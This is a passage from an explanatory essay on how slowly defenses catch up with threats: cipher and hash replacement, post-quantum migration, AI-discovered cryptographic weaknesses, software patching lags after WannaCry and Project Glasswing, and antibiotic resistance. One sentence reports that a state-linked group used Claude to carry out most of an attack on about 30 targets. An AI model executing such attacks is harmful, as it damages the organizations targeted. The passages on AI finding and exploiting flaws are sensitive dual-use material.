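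The government had begun looking for a successor to DES in 1997. It adopted AES in 2001 and withdrew DES in 2005, 28 years after Diffie and Hellman's warning. The replacement took that long even though the remedy, a longer key, was obvious from the beginning.

### What nobody has proved

These calculations assume that the attacker has no better method than trying every key. Nobody has proved this for AES or any other practical cipher. The *one-time pad* is provably secure, but it needs a fresh random key as long as the message. People trust AES because cryptographers have spent decades looking for a shortcut and have not published one that works in practice.

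A general proof of security would be very hard to find because it would also prove that P ≠ NP, which roughly means that solving some problems is much harder than checking their solutions. Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not be enough, because the hard cases could still be rare, and a cipher needs almost every randomly chosen key to be hard to find. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) mentions a November 2026 proof by a research version of Anthropic's AI model Claude that separates VP from VNP, the algebraic counterparts of P and NP. That result doesn't show that any particular cipher is secure either.

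The assumptions matter most in *public-key* encryption, which lets strangers communicate safely without first agreeing on a secret. Anyone can use the recipient's public key to scramble a message, but only the recipient has the private key that unscrambles it. In RSA, the best-known public-key system, an attacker who can split a very large number into its two prime factors can work out the private key. Finding those factors seems to be hard, although multiplying them together is easy.

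It is not nearly as hard as trying every key, though. For a number $N$, the work required by the best published general method for ordinary computers grows roughly as

$$\exp\left(1.92\,(\ln N)^{1/3}(\ln\ln N)^{2/3}\right).$$

By this formula, doubling an RSA key from 1,024 to 2,048 bits multiplies the attacker's work by about a billion. If the attacker could only guess, the same doubling would multiply the work by $2^{1024}$. This is why RSA keys have to be much longer than AES keys.

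Mathematicians can also find better methods of breaking encryption. In 1977 *Scientific American* published a 129-digit RSA challenge, along with an estimate that factoring a number of about that size would take 40 quadrillion years. Volunteers factored the challenge number in 1994, after about eight months of computing. Faster computers helped, and so did factoring methods that didn't exist in 1977.

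AI is now speeding up this kind of work. In September 2026 Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, had Claude adapt existing factoring software for graphics processors (GPUs), then used it to factor an 896-bit challenge number. According to Eisele, this took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that it was the second factoring record in 16 days. Ivezic still considers 2,048-bit keys out of reach for ordinary computers. That fits the formula, which implies that factoring a 2,048-bit key would take about 35 billion times as much work as factoring the 896-bit number, or roughly a trillion GPU-years.

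### When a government held the defense back

DES took a long time to replace partly because strong encryption had powerful opponents. Until the late 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition. Companies needed a license to export it, and for mass-market software they could usually get one only if the key was no longer than 40 bits. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours using about 250 idle workstations. The machine that cracked DES the following year could have tried every 40-bit key in 12 seconds.

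The government had a serious reason for the controls. Intelligence agencies read foreign messages and police tapped phones, and strong encryption threatened to end both. For them, encryption was the disruptive technology and weak keys were the defense against it.

In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise called the Clipper chip. It would encrypt phone calls with an 80-bit key, but government agencies would hold a copy of each chip's key and could use it with legal authorization. Every call carried a data field that let the agencies recover the key for that call, and the receiving chip used a 16-bit checksum to confirm the field was genuine. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could try random fields until one passed, which would take about 65,000 attempts on average. The user would then have strong encryption that the government couldn't unlock. Few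 people bought Clipper phones anyway, and the plan was dead by 1996.

The export controls lasted longer. Software companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors, and online shops needed encryption that customers everywhere could trust. Phil Zimmermann had released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, which soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years before dropping the case in 1996. That year, in a lawsuit by the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, a federal judge ruled that the Constitution protects source code as speech. President Clinton moved most commercial encryption off the munitions list in late 1996, and in January 2000 the Commerce Department let companies export retail products with keys of any length after a single review.

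So it took a decade of lawsuits, lobbying and defiance to free a working defense from export rules. Some of the damage lasted much longer. Many web servers kept the old export-grade settings for compatibility, and in 2015, fifteen years after the rules had changed, researchers published an attack called Logjam that made browsers and servers use them. It worked on 8.4% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular.

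### How long replacement takes

Replacement is slow even when no government obstructs it. SHA-1 is a *hash function*, which turns any file into a short fingerprint, in this case 160 bits long. Software that signs a document signs only its fingerprint. If an attacker can produce a *collision*, meaning two files with the same fingerprint, a signature on a harmless file can also be valid for a harmful one. Finding a SHA-1 collision by trial and error takes about $2^{80}$ attempts. In February 2005 Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu announced a method that needed about $2^{69}$, which is 2,048 times fewer.

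The attack still required too much computing power for anyone to demonstrate publicly, but it was a clear warning. A replacement family, SHA-2, had been a US standard since 2002. Even so, the major browsers accepted website certificates signed with SHA-1 until 2017. In February of that year, researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced the first SHA-1 collision. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets these standards for the US government, has told federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 altogether by the end of 2030.

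Website owners had little reason to switch from SHA-1 early, because they could lose visitors with old devices and would gain little security. As long as browsers accepted SHA-1, an attacker with a forged certificate could impersonate any site, including one that had switched. Browser makers solved this by setting dates after which their browsers would reject SHA-1 certificates. With an older hash function, MD5, the replacement came too late to prevent an attack. Wang and her colleagues published collisions for it in 2004, and in 2012 investigators found that a spying program called Flame had been disguised as Microsoft software using such a collision.

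Post-quantum encryption has taken even longer. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a sufficiently large quantum computer, a machine that uses quantum physics to speed up certain calculations, could factor large numbers efficiently and so break RSA. His algorithm would also break elliptic-curve cryptography, the other main family of public-key methods. AES is in much less danger, because the best known quantum attack roughly halves its effective key length, and a 256-bit key would still be long enough. RSA and elliptic curves are to be replaced by post-quantum algorithms, which run on ordinary computers and which NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) defines as algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers.

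Robert McEliece had already published a public-key system in 1978 that still has no known efficient quantum attack. But its public keys range from about a quarter of a megabyte to more than a megabyte in modern versions, compared with a few hundred bytes for RSA. NIST asked researchers for practical alternatives in 2016, 22 years after Shor's discovery, and published its first three standards eight years later, in August 2024.

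| | First credible warning | Replacement standard | Old method out of use | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES | 1977 | 2001 | 2005 (US standard withdrawn) | 28 years |
| SHA-1 | 2005 | 2002 | 2017 (websites), 2030 (US agencies' deadline) | 12 to 25 years |
| RSA and elliptic curves | 1994 | 2024 | 2030 (US agencies' deadline) | 36 years |

*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that an executive order earlier in 2026 moved the deadline for post-quantum encryption from 2035 to 2030. Google is aiming for 2029, and new equipment for American national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. The lag could still turn out longer if these deadlines are missed.

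Some of the delay was sensible. No quantum computer could run Shor's algorithm on a real key, and a hasty choice might have been worse than the old system. A candidate called SIKE reached the fourth round of NIST's process before two researchers broke its smallest version in 2022, in about an hour on an ordinary processor. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found a way to significantly weaken another candidate, the signature scheme HAWK, while it was still under evaluation.

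According to *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026), experts had reviewed HAWK for two years before the model, working largely by itself for about 60 hours, found a hidden symmetry. The symmetry cut the work of recovering a key in the smallest test version from about $2^{64}$ operations to $2^{38}$, a factor of 67 million. HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme. The contest had served its purpose, because the flaw was found before any production system depended on HAWK.

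Deployment can be quick once a standard exists and a few companies control the software. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in December 2026 that post-quantum encryption already protected about 70% of UK internet traffic (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Browser makers and large network companies had turned it on through automatic updates, probably without most people noticing. Many of these connections combine an old method with a new one, so an attacker would have to break both.

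Encryption is much harder to replace in equipment that can't update itself. Many devices check a digital signature before they install new *firmware*, the software built into their hardware. The NSA (2026) warns that the algorithm for this check may be difficult to change during a device's lifetime, so some owners will have to replace the hardware.

### Traffic that someone has already recorded

A new cipher can't protect messages that an attacker has already copied. The attacker can store them and wait for a way to read them, a strategy called "harvest now, decrypt later". Woollacott (2026) reports in *G7 sounds alarm on quantum cyber threats* that security agencies count this among their leading concerns, and the NSA states that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information for this purpose.

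The cryptographer Michele Mosca put the problem into a simple inequality. Let $x$ be the number of years the data must stay secret, $y$ the number of years the migration will take, and $z$ the number of years until someone can break the old encryption. Some data will be exposed if

$$x+y>z.$$

Suppose a hospital needs to keep its records secret for 10 years, takes 8 years to replace its encryption, and has 12 years before an attacker can break the old encryption. The hospital sends the last records under the old encryption in year 8, and they must stay secret until year 18. The attacker can read them from year 12, so they are exposed for $10+8-12=6$ years.

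| Record sent in year | Must stay secret until year | Years exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | 0 |
| 4 | 14 | 2 |
| 6 | 16 | 4 |
| 8 | 18 | 6 |

The hospital finishes its migration four years before the break, but if someone is recording what it sends, everything sent between year 2 and the end of the migration will still become readable too soon. To avoid any exposure, the hospital would have to complete the migration in two years. If the break came in year 5, the attacker could also read new records as the hospital sent them, for the three years until the migration was complete.

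The hospital can plan for $x$ and $y$, but it can't observe $z$, because an attacker who breaks a cipher has good reason to keep it secret. Britain didn't officially reveal until the 1970s that its codebreakers had read German Enigma messages during the Second World War. The lag for encryption should therefore be counted from the day an attacker can read the traffic, which may be years before the public learns of it.

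Signatures differ from encryption in that replacing them late still stops new forgeries, because a forged signature is useful only while somebody accepts the old method. This is a reason to replace the encryption of long-lived secrets before signatures, except where a signature check is built into hardware that will stay in service for decades.

### The weaknesses that AI found in late 2026

Until 2026, most people who worried about $z$ shrinking were thinking of quantum computers, but AI can now shrink it too. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November, AI agents at Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers, found two ways to attack 1,024-bit RSA with fewer resources. One is for forging a signature and the other is for factoring keys.

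Neither makes an attack easy. *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026) reports that a single forgery still takes four billion queries. An attacker sending 1,000 a second would need about 46 days. Antipov also reports a 3.5-fold reduction in the computing required, which is tiny compared with the billionfold gap between 1,024-bit and 2,048-bit keys. Kovacs describes keys of 2,048 bits and above as still secure. NIST stopped approving 1,024-bit RSA for new signatures at the end of 2013, so organizations that followed its advice had moved to longer keys more than a decade before these attacks appeared.

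On 2 December the NSA told operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" the move to post-quantum cryptography, because AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use. Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public.

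Neither company named the algorithms or published its methods, so outsiders can't judge how serious the weaknesses are. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the network company Cloudflare, had been briefed and advised people in a post to assume that the problem covers anything using RSA or elliptic curves (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Cloudflare was also one of eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, that urged organizations to adopt post-quantum encryption "as soon as possible".

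British officials agreed that the discovery was real but were calmer about it. Martin reports that Whitehouse called it new and valid but didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit it. The prime minister's office described the danger as neither imminent nor pervasive, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026). The NCSC called for urgent action but kept its existing timetable, under which the highest-priority systems should migrate by the end of 2030. Whitehouse said some people had treated these dates as optional because a quantum computer might never arrive, and that this was no longer an excuse.

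Anthropic and OpenAI cut their own schedules much more sharply. They had planned to take several more years to move their systems, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, and sooner for critical systems. Few other organizations have comparable money and staff. A hospital or water company with old equipment will probably take much longer, although it may need secrecy just as much.

The two companies' warning gives defenders time, but nobody can say how much. Because two laboratories found weaknesses independently, a third could plausibly do the same and tell nobody. Anthropic and OpenAI similarly note that American labs are not the only ones doing this research. Keeping the methods secret may delay an attacker, but it can't protect traffic that someone has already recorded.

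Defenders do have a replacement. NIST began its contest in 2016 because of quantum computers, and the resulting standards happen to rest on different mathematics from the algorithms in which AI found weaknesses. If AI had found the same flaws in 2016, defenders would have had no post-quantum standard to move to, and NIST's contest took almost eight years to produce one. The work looked premature to anyone who thought large quantum computers were decades away, but it has now saved defenders those years in responding to a threat that its organizers weren't mainly preparing for.

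The new standards may need replacing one day too. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of them, ML-KEM for encryption and ML-DSA for signatures. Otto reports that the company found no practical break but was "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run. Otto linked the research to the NSA's warning, but both Whitehouse and the joint statement treat them as separate. The NCSC doesn't think the research threatens post-quantum cryptography (Woollacott, 2026, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*).

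This uncertainty is a reason to make the next replacement easier while carrying out the current one. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) recommends building systems that let their owners swap algorithms, because cryptography is developing faster than people are used to. Similarly, the NSA wants organizations to list everywhere they use cryptography, and to buy equipment with enough spare memory and processing power to run algorithms that don't exist yet.

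## Software flaws and the race to patch them

Attackers seldom need to break a cipher, because the software around it usually contains mistakes that are easier to exploit. A program might reserve space for a 100-character name and never check whether someone has typed 10,000. The extra characters can spill into other parts of memory, and a skilled attacker can choose them so that the computer runs the attacker's instructions. Programmers call such a mistake a *vulnerability*, or flaw, and the corrected code that removes it a *patch*. Replacing a weakened cipher can take decades. The maker of a program can often patch a single flaw in days or weeks, but the patch protects only the people who install it.

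### The life of a flaw

A typical flaw goes through five stages:

1. A programmer introduces it, usually by accident.
2. Someone finds it, often years later.
3. The finder discloses it, normally to the software's maker first and to the public afterwards.
4. The maker writes and releases a patch.
5. Users install the patch.

Attackers can exploit a software flaw from when they find it until the user installs a patch. If they find it before the maker does, it is called a *zero-day* because the maker has had zero days to fix it.

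Releasing a patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the program to work out what the flaw was. This puts everyone who hasn't updated in more danger, so the industry delays publishing the details. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the usual convention, in which the finder keeps a flaw secret for 90 days or, if a patch comes out sooner, for about 45 days after the patch.

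### WannaCry

On 12 May 2017 a program called WannaCry began encrypting computer files and demanding a ransom to unlock them. It spread by itself from machine to machine and reached more than 150 countries, according to Business Matters. WannaCry exploited a flaw in Windows that the NSA had known about for years and kept for its own use. Microsoft had released a patch in mid-March, as the law firm Pinsent Masons (2017) noted, so Windows users had about two months to install it before the attack. Hackers had leaked the NSA's attack code in April.

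Many parts of England's National Health Service (NHS) had not done so. The attack affected 81 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services, and infected computers at 595 family doctors' practices. HFMA's *Cyber attack hit more than a third of trusts* gives an official estimate of 19,000 cancelled appointments, and five emergency departments had to turn some patients away.

According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation*, the government had written to the trusts in 2014 about moving off old software such as Windows XP by April 2015, and the NHS's technology body had sent out critical alerts about patching in March and April 2017. But central government had no formal way to check whether local organizations followed the advice (Public Finance's *NHS ‘did not heed warnings’ before WannaCry ransomeware attack*). The head of the National Audit Office called the attack "relatively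 unsophisticated" and said basic security practice could have prevented it.

The patch was therefore available before the attack, but organizations were slow to install it. Some of the delay is understandable. A hospital can't restart a ward's computers whenever Microsoft releases an update, and an expensive scanner may work only with an old version of Windows. But many organizations elsewhere still hadn't installed the patch in late June, when a Russian attack called NotPetya used the same flaw. The Blavatnik School of Government's *The Digital Security Equilibrium* puts the damage from the two attacks at more than $10 billion.

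### Faster attacks, slower patching

Attackers now exploit software flaws much sooner. Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins, tracks the time between the release of a patch and the first exploitation of the flaw. The average fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates an average of −7 days for 2025, meaning that attackers typically began exploiting a flaw a week before a patch was released.

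Faster patching can't stop an attack that comes before the patch. But the average covers only the small minority of flaws that attackers exploited, and a few zero-days that went unnoticed for months can lower it a lot. Many attackers still use flaws that have a patch, and patching quickly matters a great deal against them.

Users have been getting slower to patch flaws. Verizon's annual study of data breaches found that the median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 days to 43, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). The US government keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to use, and organizations had fully fixed only 26% of them, down from 38% a year earlier. One cause was that the median organization had about 50% more critical flaws to deal with than the year before (Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*). For the first time in the study's 19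 years, attackers got in more often through software flaws than with stolen passwords. The data end in October 2025, before AI tools caused a surge in newly discovered flaws.

Defenders have become much faster at catching intruders once they are inside. The median time an intruder went undetected fell from 146 days in 2015 to 14 in 2025, SecurityWeek reports, although it was as low as 10 in 2023.

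### Can defenders use up the flaws?

A program has a finite number of flaws, so defenders could in principle find them all. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, built a simple model of what happens as attackers and defenders both search harder. Suppose a system has $N$ flaws, attackers find $A$ of them at random, and defenders find $D$. Defenders have then missed a share $(N-D)/N$ of all the flaws, so the expected number that only the attackers know about is

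$$S=A\times\frac{N-D}{N}.$$

Suppose there are 100 flaws. If each side finds 10, defenders will probably have found only one of the attackers' 10, which leaves attackers with 9 zero-days. If each side finds 50, attackers have 25 zero-days. If each side finds 90, attackers have 9 again, and at 100 they have none. More searching by both sides helps attackers until defenders have found half of the flaws, and then helps defenders. If attackers find flaws twice as fast as defenders, the peak rises from 25 zero-days to 50 but still comes when defenders have found half.

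The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that discoveries grow in proportion to effort, and that nobody adds new flaws in the meantime. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that the pattern holds under reasonable changes to these assumptions. If both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws, defenders do better, because a flaw that both have found is no longer a zero-day. AI searches seem to overlap. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 18 flaws found by Anthropic's AI that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

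New code is a bigger problem for the defenders. Suppose programmers add 100 flaws a month and defenders find and fix 10% of the existing flaws each month. The total settles at 1,000, because defenders then fix 100 a month, as many as programmers add. If better tools let defenders fix 20% a month, the total settles at 500. But if programmers then use AI to write twice as much code, with the same rate of mistakes, it climbs back to 1,000. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) reports that AI coding tools are already adding to security debt, the security work that developers have put off. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected defenders to win decisively only if their tools could find a large majority of flaws, and find them faster than new ones appear.

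The formula also treats a flaw as harmless once defenders have found it, and WannaCry is a reminder that this is too generous. If users end up protected against only a fraction $f$ of the flaws that defenders find, the number that attackers can use becomes $A(N-fD)/N$. For a system with 100 flaws:

| Flaws each side finds | Usable by attackers if users patch all | If users patch 80% | If users patch 50% |
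|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 17 | 18 |
| 50 | 25 | 30 | 38 |
| 80 | 16 | 29 | 48 |
| 100 | 0 | 20 | 50 |

When users patch only half of the flaws defenders find, attackers keep gaining even at the highest levels of effort. So the defenders' advantage at high levels of effort depends on patching flaws as well as finding them.

### Why the internet has survived so far

Despite many warnings of a "Cyber Pearl Harbor", no cyberattack has caused mass casualties. The Blavatnik School of Government essay attributes this to a "digital security equilibrium" sustained by three factors.

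People rarely rely on computers alone to keep people safe. When Britain's air traffic control system failed by accident in August 2023, airlines cancelled huge numbers of flights, but planes already in the air landed safely using backup communications and manual flying. Health care is the main exception. The essay cites a University of Minnesota estimate that ransomware attacks on hospitals killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021.

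Another is that the most destructive attacks have been too difficult for most attackers. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli operation that sabotaged Iran's nuclear program, used four Windows zero-days and took years to prepare. In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, Slayton (2017) used a cost-benefit analysis of Stuxnet to argue against the common view that cyberspace favors the attacker. States that can mount such operations also have to worry about retaliation. According to the essay, this support is the one most at risk, because AI makes attacks cheaper and easier, and a terrorist group may not be as restrained as China or Russia.

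The remaining supporting argument is that defenders can use the same tools as attackers. For instance, both scan the internet for unpatched systems, and the result depends on who scans better and whether the systems' owners act on warnings. According to the essay, there is no automatic reason for defenders to lose this race, provided they keep up.

Automated bug-finders are good evidence for that view. A *fuzzer* feeds a program huge numbers of random or malformed inputs until one makes it crash, which often reveals a flaw. *Symbolic execution* tools work out which inputs would send a program down each of its possible paths. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that such tools have for years been "superhuman" at finding flaws and that anyone can download them. The tools became mainly defensive because the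 security industry paid for much of their development and defenders had better access to the systems they were testing.

Kapoor and Narayanan concede that earlier transitions were painful. When malicious programs first spread through networks, the balance was briefly "completely upset", and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. They think government action might have reduced the damage, and that AI could upset the balance again. They want AI-assisted security testing for organizations that can't afford it, and they want rewards for reporting flaws to extend beyond tech companies' products. They write that these efforts "are not automatic" because they take investment and planning. Their account is evidence that defenders can catch up, but not that they do so automatically.

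The comparison with fuzzers also has a limit. A fuzzer produces a crash, and a skilled person still has to work out how to turn the crash into an attack. AI models can increasingly do both. Anthropic reports that one of its models found a flaw in a security library that billions of devices use, and then built a working method for impersonating a bank's website. (The library's maintainers have since patched the flaw.)

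### AI discovers more than people can repair

The US defense research agency DARPA tested automated repair in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. Teams built AI systems to find and patch, without human help, flaws that the organizers had planted in widely used software. The finalists found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). SecurityPal (2026) takes the contest as evidence that fixing lags badly behind finding, but it gives the 68% as a share of the flaws found rather than of all those planted. It expects real software to be harder. A later study by Keith Hoodlet and his co-authors found that about half of AI-written patches don't work (Bressers 2026, *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*).

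The largest test so far is Project Glasswing. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release publicly because it could find and exploit flaws so well. Within about a month the organizations had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software. Mozilla, for example, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

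Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anyone can read and reuse their code, and volunteers maintain many of them. Repairs to these projects have been much slower. The table's May figures come from Anthropic and the Cloud Security Alliance. The November figures come from two 2026 EconoTimes articles, *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* and *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*.

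| Open-source flaws | May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by AI | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers had patched 6% of the reported flaws by May and 12% by November, but the backlog tripled. The true number of patches is probably higher, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it.

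The security company VulnCheck gives a much harsher figure of under 1%. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings. The 217 comes from Anthropic's public ledger, which doesn't match Anthropic's other counts. The comparison is also unfair, because outside reviewers had checked only 6,376 of the findings (6,009 of them were real), and maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the ledger also leaves out all fixes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make in their own products.

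VulnCheck's complaints about quality are stronger. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% of the flaws high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% of the same flaws that way. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected early on that Anthropic was withholding the details outsiders would need to judge its claims.

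Still, Anthropic and its critics agree that the bottleneck has moved from finding flaws to fixing them. For each finding, someone has to reproduce the problem, judge how serious it is, write a report, and design and test a fix. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot of this process in which GitHub and Microsoft started with thousands of raw AI findings and ended with 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

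Companies that fix their own code move much faster. Anthropic's business customers used another Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Microsoft fixed a record 622 in a single monthly update in July. These companies have paid staff who can change the code without waiting for a volunteer. AI could also reduce the volunteers' work if it became reliable at writing patches, but if half of its patches failed, the volunteers would only have more to check.

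### Getting the patches installed

Users also have to keep up with newly reported flaws. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the public catalog of software flaws passed 100,000 new entries for 2026 on 13 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. An expert at VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI-assisted searching, though Glasswing accounts for only about 0.5% of the entries.

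Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, report that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to install patches. They also describe a week in November when outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and the Federal Aviation Administration, which suggests that hurried patching was breaking systems. Organizations normally test patches before installing them to avoid such failures, so some of the delay that exposes them to attackers also protects them from faulty updates.

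Some patches never reach users. Roi Nisimi looked for flaws that developers had fixed in the code they were working on but not in the version people were running (Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*). Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu version of Linux, has adapted by moving to a two-week update cycle (Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026)). Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, saw signs in November that the surge of AI-prompted patches had peaked. If he is right, searchers may be starting to run out of flaws that current models can find, although a stronger model could find more.

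### What attackers have done with AI

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers can use flaw-finding AI too. In 2025, one attacker using AI agents hit 17 organizations in one month, according to Analytics Drift. That November, Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 targets. Claude carried out most of the operation, and a few of the break-ins succeeded. But Kutscher did not consider 2025 the year breaches became the direct result of AI, because the vast majority still came from ordinary human and organizational failures.

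The evidence from 2026 is more worrying. Google counted 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig (2026), in *Google*). At that pace the 2026 total would be about 210, two-thirds more than in 2025. Google's researchers attribute the increase more to attackers quickly exploiting known flaws than to new zero-days, and think attackers may be using AI to analyze patches and announcements.

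In one case an AI research agent found a serious flaw in a remote-access product. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of the public announcement, and five more had joined in within a week. The discovery was meant to help defenders, but it gave attackers a way into organizations that took more than four days to patch, and the median organization takes 43 days.

Cornelißen reports VulnCheck's finding that the share of flaws attackers exploit has held steady at about 1.4%. If the number of flaws has doubled, the number that attackers exploit has doubled too. (VulnCheck evidently counts more cases of exploitation than Google does.) The steady share is good news mainly for security teams deciding what to patch first, because they can leave more than 98% of flaws until later.

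AI also makes it harder to keep a flaw secret while the software's maker prepares a patch. The computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can turn small public clues about a flaw into a working attack, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026). Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the company's waiting period before disclosure from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. A shorter deadline gives attackers less time to find the same flaw independently, but puts more pressure on volunteers who were already asking for fewer reports.

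### Hospitals, schools and small utilities

The organizations people depend on most are often the least able to keep up with patching. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) contrasts Google's Chrome browser, which gets frequent updates, with critical infrastructure, where flaws can stay unpatched for years or even decades. Some of these systems have to run without interruption, while others use software whose developer has gone out of business or need an old program to communicate with other equipment. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, adds that smaller organizations can't afford large security teams or the most talented staff. He reviewed nine arguments that cyberspace favors attackers and nine that it favors defenders, and concluded that AI's effect is too varied for a single answer about which side it helps.

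Many organizations with weak security have been safe so far because attackers haven't had time to target them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) starts from the finding that more flaws are available than attackers can exploit. If a criminal group has the staff to attack ten hospitals a month, that limit protects the other hospitals, however bad their software is. AI agents could let the same group attack hundreds, using flaws that have had patches for years. Defenders could then be worse off even if AI never found another zero-day.

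Project Glasswing reaches few of these organizations directly. It added about 150 members in over 15 countries, while England alone had 236 NHS trusts when WannaCry struck. In October 2026 Anthropic merged the project into a program with three levels of access (Todd 2026, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*). But a small hospital would gain little from a tool for finding flaws in software it didn't write and can't change. It benefits when its suppliers fix their products, but only if someone installs the updates.

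Suppliers can do some of that work by updating their products automatically, as browser makers do. When nobody can patch a machine quickly, hospitals can keep it off the main network, require a second proof of identity at login and keep backups that an intruder can't reach. These defenses are old and fairly cheap. According to the ICO, Britain's data regulator, NHS technicians found after WannaCry that all the affected organizations had the same weaknesses and could have protected themselves with simple steps. But each organization needed someone with the time to take those steps.

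## Antibiotics: a defense that wears out faster than it is replaced

An *antibiotic*, a drug that kills bacteria or stops them from multiplying, gradually loses its effect because people use it, unlike a software patch, which keeps working for as long as anyone runs the program. Antibiotics are a countermeasure to bacterial infection, which is a threat but not a technology. The threat adapts through *resistance*, the ability of some bacteria to survive a drug.

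Antibiotics were a very effective defense, and in most cases they still are. Pneumococcal pneumonia that had reached the blood killed more than 80% of patients before penicillin and fewer than 20% with it. American deaths from infectious disease fell by about 3% a year from 1900 to 1937, largely because of cleaner water and better living conditions, and then by about 8% a year until 1952, as sulfa drugs and penicillin came into use. Chemotherapy, transplants and bowel surgery would be far more dangerous without antibiotics.

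### How a rare strain takes over

Bacteria sometimes make mistakes when they copy their DNA. Most of these mutations are useless or harmful, but a few change the protein that a drug attacks or help the cell pump the drug out. A person with a serious infection may carry a billion bacteria. If one cell in a hundred million has a mutation that protects it, the patient already carries about ten resistant bacteria when taking the first pill.

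Suppose that every six hours the drug cuts the number of ordinary bacteria to a tenth, while the resistant ones double.

| Hours of treatment | Ordinary bacteria | Resistant bacteria | Resistant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000,000 | 10 | 0.000001% |
| 12 | 10,000,000 | 40 | 0.0004% |
| 24 | 100,000 | 160 | 0.16% |
| 36 | 1,000 | 640 | 39% |
| 48 | 10 | 2,560 | 99.6% |

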